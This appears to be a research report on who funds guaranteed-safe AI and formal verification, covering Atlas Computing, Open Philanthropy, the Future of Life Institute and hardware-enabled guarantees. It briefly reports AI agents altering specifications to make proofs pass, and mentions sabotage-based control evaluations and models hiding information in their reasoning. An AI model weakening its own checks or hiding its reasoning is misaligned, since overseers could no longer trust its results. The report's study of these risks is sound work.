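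Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists Atlas and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the sources of the institute's grants. So some of the fund's money probably reached Topos through Atlas while the fund was also supporting Topos directly. Topos gives no amounts, but adding Atlas's income to Topos's counts some dollars twice.

The first prototype, InterAgent, was meant to test whether ordinary software developers could write and debug formal specifications with help from AI. In *Atlas Computing*, Miyazono (2024) planned to start with Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean or Rocq, where people can state and prove what the programs do. This was a good question to test because easier proofs won't help developers much if they can't tell a right specification from a wrong one.

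The grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, continued this work by funding an AI tool to generate, review and validate formal specifications for code. An earlier version of Schmidt Sciences' page *Evan Miyazono* lists the grant under AI Safety Science, a programme now called Science of Trustworthy AI. The page gives no amount, so the $300,000 figure comes only from the ledger. In March 2025, Miyazono reported an unannounced grant for the same purpose, with a focus on turning plain-language descriptions of cryptography into formal ones. The grant counts under tools, not core, because it pays for one general tool.

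An invented example shows why validation is a separate job. Suppose an engineer wants a program that encrypts messages, and writes that decrypting an encrypted message with the same key must return the original. In symbols, for every key k and message m:

decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m

Any encryption program should satisfy this specification, but so would a program whose encrypt and decrypt functions both return the message unchanged. A proof assistant would accept a proof that this useless program meets the specification, because the engineer forgot to require secrecy. A tool that validates specifications should expose the omission, for instance by showing the engineer the useless program to accept or reject.

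By April 2025 the project was called the Specification IDE (an IDE is the program in which developers write and test code). In an update that month, Miyazono described how Atlas would divide the work with another nonprofit, the Beneficial AI Foundation. Atlas would check that a specification was the right one, and the foundation would check that the code met it. A year later, the verification of the xv6 kernel showed that Atlas had chosen the harder task.

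There is little evidence about how well the tool worked. Miyazono's three later updates, from August 2025 to February 2026, give no results or user numbers for it, so a donor reading only those updates could not tell whether it had helped any developer outside Atlas write a better specification. Their absence from a general newsletter doesn't prove that the tool failed, since Atlas was reporting on the project to Schmidt Sciences every month.

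Atlas also paid for work outside software verification. In 2024 Mehmet Sencan spent three months on prototypes of hardware-enabled governors, devices that would let inspectors track AI chips somewhat as they track nuclear material. Jason Gross, who worked on getting AI to translate informal mathematics and requirements into formal language, left in early 2025 to pursue larger projects of that kind. Miyazono presented the departure as a spin-out, in line with Atlas's launch plan to turn promising work into separate organizations.

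### How the goals of 2024 turned out

Miyazono set four main goals for 2024. He wanted to hold a 200-person conference on AI designs with provable safety properties, and to persuade at least one government official to help train more researchers in AI and formal verification. He also wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to accept provable safety as an important approach, and he wanted to find money and a leader for the toxicity contest.

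The conference took longer than planned and changed its subject. In spring 2025, Atlas brought together about 40 researchers, company staff and philanthropists at a Guaranteed Safe AI Summit. Miyazono reported a few small wins and hopes of a large collaboration. A larger meeting, FMxAI, followed in the autumn for people who work on both formal methods and AI. According to Miyazono's November 2025 update, 70 percent of survey respondents said they would come again and would highly recommend it to colleagues. He didn't give the attendance or the number of responses, so it's unclear whether Atlas ever reached 200 people. The ledger lists a separate project to reimburse people's costs for another FMxAI event in June 2026, which suggests the meeting has continued.

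Atlas's updates describe contacts in government, but Atlas has not claimed to have won any new support there. In February 2024, Miyazono already had supporters inside several American agencies, including the defence research agency DARPA and the National Security Agency, and they told him that the main shortage was of trained people. Windham attended a NIST meeting that July. None of the four updates from April 2025 to February 2026 mentions NIST or an official who agreed to expand training. Persuasion can take years, though, and officials don't always say what changed their minds.

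Atlas appears to have dropped the toxicity contest. Miyazono had put it on hold for "another month or two" in the same message in which he made it a goal for the year. He did not mention it in his July 2024 update or in the four he sent between April 2025 and February 2026. The contest was the part of the plan that would have tested specifications in the physical world, where guaranteed-safe AI faces its hardest problem. Without it, Atlas tested its ideas mainly on software, which people already knew how to specify.

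Atlas fell well short as a $2 million attempt to establish AI with quantitative guarantees, but it did better at organizing a small field. It produced a list of tools to build, got prototypes under way and started a recurring meeting. Whether that was worth the money depends on how much the meetings and the report changed what other people built, and no one seems to have measured that.

### A change of strategy

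In August 2025, Atlas Computing told supporters it was "back, and better than ever". It planned to list the most important neglected problems with powerful AI and make it easy for specialists to work on them in companies, nonprofits or government. In November it published a list of organizations it thought someone should create. By February 2026 its aim was an "AI Resilient future", with about twenty challenges in cybersecurity alone, and Miyazono was looking for staff and funders.

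He justifies the change by saying that grantmakers often complain they can't find organizations able to solve the problems they care about. Most incubators pick a promising founder and help that person find an idea, whereas Atlas would start with the problem, design a solution, and then recruit an experienced professional to run it.

Atlas Computing's job adverts show the change. *Formal Verification and AI Research Director*, evidently from the earlier period, was for someone to help build "an ecosystem for AI systems with provable properties". *Field Strategist* was for three to seven people to plan new organizations in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the protection of public information, and it does not mention formal verification.

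A third advert, Atlas Computing's *Incubated Founder*, sets out what success would mean. Founders would spend six months to two years planning how to secure AI infrastructure, for example by protecting models from theft or proving what a data centre is being used for. They would then pitch the plan to funders like Coefficient Giving and launch an organization with a grant of around $10 million, nearly five times what Atlas itself raised on its ledger. Miyazono has started organizations before, but Atlas has yet to show that it can launch one of that size.

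Atlas continued formal verification, but it was no longer the main work Atlas asked donors to fund. Alexandre Rademaker, a formal methods researcher at Atlas, is technical lead of CSLib, which aims to write all of undergraduate computer science in Lean.

### The 2026 award and Convergent Research

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Atlas receive $2,049,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $727,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. The two amounts together exceed the ledger's total by 34 percent. The recommendations were timely, because Atlas's balance in April 2026 would have covered about two months of spending at the average rate.

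At that rate, the new money would last almost three years, but the new plans cost more. Field strategists' salaries range from $140,000 to about $200,000, so a cohort of three to seven would cost $420,000 to $1.4 million a year before benefits. Founders would earn $150,000 to $250,000 each. Paying seven strategists at the top of the range would alone use up the award in about two years.

The award also makes Atlas heavily dependent on the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the $800,000 in Speculation Grants did arrive, about three-quarters of the $4.85 million Atlas has raised or won came through that fund.

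The $2,776,000 award is for "General support of Atlas Computing". It would count as core based on the 2024 launch announcement, but by 2026 Atlas described its work as creating organizations to handle large risks from AI, starting with the security of AI infrastructure. The award is adjacent under that description, even if some of it pays for Lean work or another FMxAI meeting. What looks like the fund's largest grant for guaranteed-safe AI may have been meant to support Miyazono and his new plan.

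The receiving charity was Convergent Research, the nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations. It had been connected with Atlas from the beginning, because Miyazono had written the toxicity proposal for Convergent. In August 2025 he told supporters that he had become a research fellow there. He explained that his work on formal verification and hardware controls for AI made more sense at the scale of a focused research organization, and that he would do much of it at Convergent. Atlas's move away from verification was therefore partly a transfer of that work to Convergent.

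In the same message, Miyazono announced that the IRS had recognized Atlas as a charity in its own right, so a tax problem doesn't explain why the grant went to Convergent. A more likely reason is that Convergent may now handle Atlas's payroll and money, while Atlas keeps its name and its own plan. Convergent Research's *Field Strategist*, a 2026 listing for a job at Atlas, gives Convergent as the employer. This is weak evidence, because the employer shown on a job board may only be the owner of the recruiting account used to post the job. Neither the listing nor Miyazono's profile at Convergent describes a merger.

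This arrangement makes Atlas's funding harder to trace. Metagov holds the funds on the Open Collective ledger, and the 2026 award, the largest grant Atlas has ever won, goes to Convergent, so it may never appear in Atlas's public accounts.

Oath Technologies' award from the same round also went to Convergent, so Oath could be one of the projects that Miyazono moved there. If so, it might work on verified software, which would count as tools, or on hardware controls, which would count as adjacent. But his updates since the move don't mention Oath.

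## Why has Open Philanthropy given so little to this agenda?

The technical AI safety team at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for fellowships with the team from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's only known grant to an organization that set out to build guaranteed-safe AI is $100,000 to Atlas Computing. That grant came under a different programme and is less than a thousandth of the team's 2025 total.

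Open Philanthropy does not seem to have publicly explained why it has given so little to this agenda. But it has published a long description of the technical research it wants, and years ago it published its doubts about another theoretical agenda. Both help in judging possible explanations.

### What the $100,000 was for

The grant to Atlas was for "exploration and proposal development", according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing — Research Exploration*. (Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, acts on Open Philanthropy's recommendations.) Atlas would explore "various topics in technical AI safety" and write concrete project proposals that someone might fund later. Formal specifications appear only in the description of Atlas, so Atlas could have spent all the money on other subjects and still served the grant's stated purpose. The award date is blank, but Good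 Ventures lists the grant among others from 2025.

Open Philanthropy put the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" rather than "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the usual heading for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says its capacity-building calls are meant to get more people working on AI risk and to help those who already do. Other grants under the capacity-building heading in the funder's grants list include $77,000 for research scholarships in Argentina and $1,647,005 in general support for the London Initiative for Safe AI.

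The heading shows only which programme the grant belonged to. Nothing public shows that the technical staff considered formal verification, let alone rejected it. Open Philanthropy also applies its headings loosely. It listed a $500,000 leadership training programme under AI risk, though that sounds more like capacity building than Atlas's work does.

A small grant for writing proposals isn't much of an endorsement either, because it lets a funder see what a full project would look like before deciding whether to pay for one. Open Philanthropy offered "planning grants" of three or six months for this purpose in its 2025 call for technical research, and the Atlas grant may have been one of them. This is a guess, because Good Ventures doesn't mention a call for the Atlas grant, while its *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* does mention the call that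 led to that grant.

The grant counts as core in the totals because Good Ventures describes Atlas as investigating formal specifications "for steering future AI models". This classification is generous, since the grant is for exploring various topics.

### Other grants with some resemblance

The $100,000 is a minimum, because Open Philanthropy has made more than 2,600 grants and often describes them in only a sentence or two. Some grants with general titles such as "AI Alignment Research" may have paid for work on certified robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer.

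Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — AI Alignment Research* lists a $140,000 grant to the university for research on ways to "verify" how far an AI system is aligned with human values. The description doesn't mention proofs, and a researcher could do this kind of verification with questionnaires or test scenarios.

A larger grant is closer to guaranteed-safe AI in its methods. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson's research at the University of Texas at Austin, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety*. The research combines AI safety with computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computing a problem requires. Results in that field can be guarantees of a sort, for instance that no efficient program can break a certain code. But they concern classes of problems and programs,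 whereas guaranteed-safe AI needs a statement about what one system will do in a modelled environment. Open Philanthropy made the grant under AI risk, so that programme does fund mathematics.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,186,000 for the Future of Life Institute's call for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes this call as the first wave of a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk, with about $6 million planned for that wave. Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute during the evaluation of proposals. None of the money counts towards the agenda, because it went into a mixed pool nine years before guaranteed-safe AI had a name.

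### The 2025 call for technical research

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Focused research organizations were eligible, although new ones faced a higher bar.

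Open Philanthropy staff listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where they would be hard to convince. None of the 21 is guaranteed-safe AI or the formal verification of AI systems. *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the areas, includes several that a verification project could try to apply under.

| Research area | Marking | What a verification project could offer | Main difficulty |
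|---|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Favourite | A figure for the chance of a rare bad output | Staff wanted estimates, and a proved limit is much harder |
| Control evaluations, in which one team builds safeguards and another plays an AI trying to sabotage them | Favourite | A verifier as one of the safeguards | The test is whether attackers get through |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases, or why training produces the networks it does | None | Theorems about how networks behave on new inputs | Assumptions must hold for real networks |
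| Toy models for interpretability | None | Proofs about very small networks | The work should eventually apply to large language models |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | High bar | The whole agenda | Applicants need a strong case that the central problems are tractable |

Estimating rare misbehaviour is the best fit. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one input in a billion. A test of a million random inputs would find no failures 99.9 percent of the time. If the rate were ten times higher, it would still find none 99 percent of the time, so the test is little help in distinguishing the two rates.

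Importance sampling gets around this by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for it. Imagine that the disastrous answer appears whenever the input contains a certain phrase, which one input in a billion does. Researchers put the phrase in half of 1,000 test inputs and see 500 failures. The phrase is 500 million times more common in the test than in ordinary use, so each failure counts as only one 500-millionth of a failure:

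(500 ÷ 500,000,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1 in a billion

This is the right answer, but the researchers got it because they knew the phrase. If another phrase also triggers the failure and none of their inputs contains it, their estimate will be too low and they won't be able to tell. A level 9 verifier on the scale used by Dalrymple and colleagues must give an upper limit that also covers triggers nobody thought of.

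Staff were more excited about activation extrapolation, in which researchers model the distribution of activity inside the network and calculate how much of it would lead to the bad output. This might work when the triggers are too rare or complicated to find. So far, though, importance sampling has done better in the comparison Open Philanthropy cites. Neither method includes a world model, so they don't address whether the output would hurt anyone.

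Open Philanthropy wants this research for reasons close to those behind guaranteed-safe AI. Under the heading "Trust from first principles", staff wrote that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, and that AI needs something similar. They also wanted methods that would still work on superhuman systems, including ways to predict "whether the actions they might take are sufficiently safe".

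Open Philanthropy called repeatedly attacking and repairing systems necessary for keeping the chance of catastrophic failure low, while Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance. Both claims could be true, since testing can be necessary without being sufficient, but a funder who starts from Open Philanthropy's claim will mostly look for people to run attacks.

Some of the eligibility rules would also have excluded common guaranteed-safe designs. In the research area on alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on inputs that made it misbehave), applicants had to improve a single model's worst behaviour. They could not rely on other software around the model to catch bad outputs, because staff expected monitoring models to have defects too. The rule also excludes a small proof checker that people have read line by line, although this worry applies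 less to it.

Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas but said it would prioritize applications within them. It also said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well and was not meant to rank research by importance.

Coefficient Giving's known calls from 2026 cover other topics. Its AI governance *Request for Proposals* had a deadline of 25 January. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February, and Coefficient Giving then began winding down the fund behind it. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10 million to $30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Another technical call may follow, since MATS tells prospective fellows that they might write a section of one.

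### Refusal, priority, silence and guesswork

Open Philanthropy has given little to this agenda, but the evidence that it rejected the idea is thin.

The best evidence would be a statement from Open Philanthropy declining to fund this agenda, but none is public. No statement by its current staff for or against formal guarantees is known either.

The 2025 call's list of priority areas leaves out this agenda, so a verification proposal started at a disadvantage in that round unless the applicant could fit it into one of the listed areas. The omission doesn't show that staff had studied the agenda and found it lacking, because they said the list reflected what they knew.

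Open Philanthropy's silence about this agenda is weak evidence, because funders don't comment on most of the things they don't fund. Moskovitz's 2026 gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund don't amount to a comment from Open Philanthropy either.

Everything else is guesswork by outsiders, including the explanations weighed below.

### When Open Philanthropy did publish its doubts

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, despite "strong reservations" about its research. Staff had found the work especially hard to evaluate, so they arranged a review of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. All five belonged to the Agent Foundations agenda, which sought to describe mathematically how an ideal AI system would reason and make decisions.

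The advisers mainly doubted the work's relevance. An abstract of the review, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, reports their consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They also thought it had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI systems the right values and partly because its research might improve.

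Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* restated these doubts but still recommended $3,750,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* added $2,652,500 over two years, this time naming a committee as the grant's investigator. The three grants total about $6.9 million, or 69 times what Atlas received.

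Agent Foundations was a different agenda from guaranteed-safe AI, and the objection about deep learning doesn't apply well to the latter. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand reasoning itself before knowing what kind of machine would do it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the AI system may be a neural network that nobody understands, and check what it produces.

The difficulty of evaluation applies better to this agenda. In 2016, staff couldn't easily judge the quality of MIRI's research. In 2025, Open Philanthropy warned applicants with entirely new agendas that its staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". A machine can check a proof, though it couldn't check a theory of ideal reasoning. But a grantmaker would still need people who know the field to judge whether the specification and the world model are worth proving anything about.

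### Which explanation fits the record?

Open Philanthropy may think the agenda is intractable. The best evidence is its warning that some research has an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". A sceptic might well say that about proofs of AI safety, but staff said it about new model architectures and conceptual work on AI risk. They also called the worst-case guarantees from most learning theory poor, but invited people to improve on them. MIRI's history is further evidence that doubts alone needn't keep a grant down to $100,000. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) notes that fundamental research often takes decades to pay off, but says there might still be enough time.

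A shortage of good applicants is a more plausible explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, which was open to any subject, had only a handful of clear verification projects. The Atlas grant also paid someone to write proposals, as a funder short of them might do. A count of the 2025 applications by subject would help settle this, but none is public. The shortage may partly result from calls that don't mention verification. When the British Safeguarded AI programme requested software with machine-checked proofs, it found researchers to write it.

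Staff time limits what gets into a call. MATS says writing one section usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. After the 2025 deadline, Open Philanthropy told late applicants to expect slow replies because most of the staff had moved on to other stages of the project. Limited staff time can explain why the call stopped at 21 areas, but not why verification wasn't one of them.

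The staff's backgrounds may explain that. MATS lists two program officers. Max Nadeau did research on robustness and interpretability, and Jake Mendel is a former research scientist at Apollo Research whose listed interests include interpretability. Neither man's description mentions formal methods. Twelve of the 21 areas are about making models withstand attack or understanding how they work internally.

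Open Philanthropy has also said in its guide that, where possible, it is more sensible to answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments "than by doing math or theorizing". Its grants mostly fit this preference. The June 2025 grants listed in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* include $499,597 for a study of frontier model behaviour at UC Berkeley and $244,614 for work on stopping models from hiding information in their written reasoning. A month earlier, a Berkeley lab got $2,587,634 to buy computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*.

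Aaronson's grant is an exception to this preference. Even so, a preference for experiments and a list built around what the evaluators knew explain Open Philanthropy's limited giving better than a considered rejection of the agenda would. Open Philanthropy stated both itself, and both could be true without anyone there having concluded that guaranteed-safe AI can't work.

If this is right, an applicant might do best to propose a verification project that is also an experiment on current models. For example, AI agents in the xv6 project sometimes altered specifications to make proofs easier, so an applicant could study how often agents weaken specifications without their supervisors noticing. Such a study could have fit the 2025 call's area on models that learn to exploit the mistakes of the people checking them.

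## What has the Future of Life Institute funded, and why does it favour provable safety?

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large risks from technology. Its president, Max Tegmark, argues that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff preferred experiments on today's models. The institute has funded a broader range of work than his argument suggests. Formal verification received about 5 percent of its first grants programme, and in 2024 the institute put $1 million into AI-chip hardware.

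### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, which its co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for. The conference led to a promise of $10 million from Elon Musk and a research priorities document, which named verification as a field and became the basis for a grants programme. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers asked for $105 million. The institute awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

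Three of the projects were about formal verification, and a fourth used its methods. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises each proposal.

| Grant holder | Amount | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon University | $200,000 | Make it less laborious to verify AI systems that control physical machines |
| Alex Aiken, Stanford University | $100,813 | Generate programs that reason with probabilities, and prove them correct |
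| Ramana Kumar, University of Cambridge | $36,750 | Build toy agents that use proofs to decide whether to modify themselves |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford University | $250,000 | Attach certificates of accuracy to probability estimates |

Platzer, who also co-wrote the proof about water tanks of any size, already had a verification tool called KeYmaera. Engineers had used it to analyse ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The analysis took considerable effort, which was worthwhile for a system used worldwide but would be too much for most products.

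Aiken's project addressed errors that testing easily misses. For example, a program might calculate a 3 percent chance that a pedestrian will cross when its own model implies 5 percent. The program wouldn't crash, and the answer would look reasonable. A proof that the program follows the laws of probability would rule out such mistakes, though the model could still be wrong.

Kumar's project was the most theoretical. Suppose an AI agent will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that the new version acts safely. The new version will also use proofs to justify its actions, so the old one has to rely on the proof system proving only true statements. But a consistent, sufficiently strong proof system can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and an inconsistent one could prove that any action is safe. Researchers had worked out partial solutions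 on paper, and Kumar proposed to turn them into software.

The institute also gave $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink, who thought this approach was a mistake. He argued that proofs about self-improving machines show little because they depend on unrealistic assumptions about the world, which is still the main objection to guaranteed-safe AI. He proposed testing small, reversible changes against experience instead.

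The grants to Platzer, Aiken and Kumar total $337,563, or 5 percent of the $6.7 million total for the 37 listed awards. Including Ermon's grant raises the share to about 9 percent. The institute reports different totals, $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The totals may differ because the listed amounts were recommendations. The institute paid them in instalments, and later payments depended on progress.

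Platzer's grant combined a model of the physical world with a verifier, so it would count as core based on its content. But like the rest of the 2015 money, it predates the agenda and is not included in the totals.

The programme's results are hard to judge. Open Philanthropy reviewed it after a year and a half and found its own contribution difficult to assess, because the main aim had been to grow the field of AI safety. By that standard, a verification project could succeed by keeping a researcher in the field, even if nobody used its software.

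### Why Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) assumes that some future AI systems will be malicious or serve malicious people, and will hack as well as the best human hackers. Training a model to behave well makes bad behaviour rarer, but an attacker needs only one prompt that still works, and anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it. But no AI system, however clever, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

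They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out. AI would not write the proof checker. One existing checker, for a mathematical language called Metamath, has only 300 lines of code.

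For example, researchers can train a neural network to sort by giving it unsorted lists and their sorted versions. The network's method is encoded in a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret, so a second AI system extracts the method and writes it as an ordinary program. The specification requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in the right order. Once the checker has accepted a proof that the program does this for every list, people can run the program and discard the network.

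Dalrymple and colleagues would allow the use of a neural network that people can't understand, as long as a verifier checked it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well. Small changes to a network's numbers gradually improve its answers, whereas a small change to an ordinary program often breaks it. Once a network has learned a method, an ordinary program that uses the same method could run just as fast.

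They were also optimistic about finding proofs, because AI was already good at searching huge numbers of possibilities in games like Go. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If every step doubles the number of candidates, a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Two separate 20-step proofs have 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ in total, or about 2.1 million.

The forecast about proofs has held up well, as the verification of the xv6 kernel showed. But xv6 is ordinary software, so its verification is no evidence that anyone can extract the knowledge stored in a large neural network. Tegmark (2025) conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* that people will be able to extract a larger fraction of networks' knowledge as the networks become more intelligent. If so, the most powerful systems might be easier to control than weaker ones.

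Human experts can do this with only some of their knowledge. A physicist can write down how a ball falls, but not exactly how they recognise a friend's face. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI system may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. The two hope that other AI systems can extract the knowledge sooner.

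Proofs protect people only if machines require them before acting. Under the plan, AI chips, DNA synthesisers and drones would contain secure hardware that blocks any action without a valid proof. If terrorists tried to use AI to design and spread a virus, the chips would not run an uncertified design program, the synthesiser would not make the DNA without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off.

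The synthesiser's rule is the hardest part of this example to write, because somebody would have to define which DNA is safe for people. Atlas Computing's toxicity contest might have been a first step towards such definitions, but it never got under way. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easier specifications, such as one that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from the one that troubled Kumar. By this theorem, a statement that is true in every world that fits a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find.

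That follows for a computer that the assumptions describe completely, but not for most things in the physical world, because engineers' assumptions usually allow more than can really happen. Suppose the engineers of the 100-litre water tank know only that the inlet delivers at most 3 litres a second, when in fact it never delivers more than 2. They can't prove that it is safe to open the valve at 93 litres, because their assumptions allow the level to reach 102 litres three seconds later, although the real level never goes above 99. They lack a proof because they don't know enough about the pipe, and an attacker has nothing to exploit.

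Tegmark and Omohundro's more practical argument is stronger. A clever attacker can manufacture evidence that a system is safe, but can't fake a proof that a sound checker will accept. This is a good reason to use proofs wherever people can write the specification and the world model, though it doesn't show that they can do so for everything that matters.

### After Vitalik Buterin's gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave the institute a large amount of shiba inu, a "meme coin". He expected it to get $10 million to $25 million for the coins. The institute got roughly $500 million and turned to political advocacy, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), a news story on a cryptocurrency exchange's website.

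The institute had evidently spent or transferred nearly all of the gift by 2024. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* gives its total assets that year as $6.35 million, with revenue of $21.3 million and expenses of $17.4 million. If the institute moved some of the money to other organizations, later grants from the gift may appear under their names. This would have a precedent, since the Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed the donor-advised fund behind the 2015 grants.

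The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* highlights six grants to institutions, none of them for formal verification. Five supported a youth movement for AI policy, a study of AI and global risks, reporting on AI's harms, research on the economics of AI, and a leadership project at The Elders, which Nelson Mandela founded. The sixth went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". The association promotes research and tries to shape policy. Its grant doesn't count as core because its stated mission doesn't mention world models or verifiers.

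These six are only some of the institute's grants that year, and it made many of the others through calls for proposals. A later call, "Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI", closed in February 2025. Its title suggests work on public participation rather than proofs.

### The Beneficial AI Foundation

Tegmark also works with the Beneficial AI Foundation, the nonprofit that planned to prove that code met the specifications Atlas had checked. The foundation has its own tax number and files its own tax return, so it is legally separate from the Future of Life Institute. It has been tax-exempt since March 2023, according to PlainCharity, a directory of American charities.

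It is small, with assets of $721,000 in 2024, down 41 percent from about $1.23 million the year before, according to Grantable, a website that summarises tax filings. It made two grants that year totalling $360,000, and PlainCharity gives its revenue as $125,000. If its investments neither gained nor lost much, it spent about $275,000 on everything else that year, including its own research.

Impala, a similar website, lists two grantees of the Beneficial AI Foundation: the University of California, Berkeley, with $440,300 in total, and Good Ventures, with $314,200. The Berkeley money has no stated purpose, so it can't go under any of the three labels. Good Ventures normally gives money away, so its entry could be a mistake in the data, or the foundation may have returned unused money. If it returned money, Good Ventures once supported the foundation, and Open Philanthropy may have given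 this agenda more than its known $100,000 grant. The tax return might settle the question.

More is known about the foundation's research. *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg, a researcher at the foundation, on two benchmarks that measure how well language models verify software. The first has 7,141 examples in Lean and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust. The most impressive AI proofs so far have been of mathematical theorems, and their techniques don't transfer directly to software. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had called for something similar to these benchmarks, a large database of correct programs with their specifications and proofs.

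Tegmark's team is also working on the encrypted messaging app Signal, which he wants to make the first formally verified messaging app. The 2023 paper proposed encrypted messaging as an early target because its requirements are easier to specify than those for AI in general. Both projects count as tools. A verified Signal would protect people's messages from AI hackers but would not provide any assurance about what an AI system does.

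### The 2024 hardware round

In the second half of 2024, the institute joined Tallinn and Blake Borgeson in funding a special round on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran using the S-Process. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) puts the total at $4.1 million, just above the top of its estimated range.

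The grantees were to show that these mechanisms are feasible and bring them closer to use. The mechanisms are meant to let parties who don't trust each other confirm that everyone is keeping an agreement about AI, without exposing private information. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of training runs. A sealed device on each chip could count the chip's operations and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. The other country could check the signature without seeing the model or its data. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its signing key and could no longer sign statements.

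This resembles what Tegmark and Omohundro call a "provable contract", in which secure hardware checks that an action follows agreed rules before allowing it. In the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Omohundro suggests that fairly simple hardware of this kind could help groups resolve many social dilemmas by binding all the parties at once.

| Grantee | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson |
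|---|---|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,229,000 | none | $113,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | none | $135,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | none | $85,000 |
| University of Southern California | none | $493,000 | $19,000 |
| Oregon State University | none | $254,000 | $17,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | none | $209,000 | $24,000 |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | none | $23,000 | $6,000 |
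| Center for AI Safety | none | $21,000 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists every grant as general support, so it is hard to tell what each recipient was meant to build. Earendil's entries name a "Security Layers Project" and a "Standards Infrastructure Project". The first was probably about protecting the devices, and the second about helping devices from different makers follow common rules. TamperSec's name suggests that it detects or prevents tampering.

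Tallinn and the institute had no grantees in common. Tallinn funded only companies, while the institute's $1 million went entirely to universities and nonprofits, perhaps because a charity finds it easier to give to them. Borgeson contributed to every grant.

The whole round counts as adjacent, because such devices check how people use chips rather than what an AI system does. Tegmark and Omohundro would see the hardware and the proofs as parts of one plan, because their chips would run only programs that carry a proof of safety. If researchers learn to write such proofs for powerful AI systems, a flexible device could require them, and these grants will have helped pay for a guaranteed-safe system.

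### Counting independent supporters

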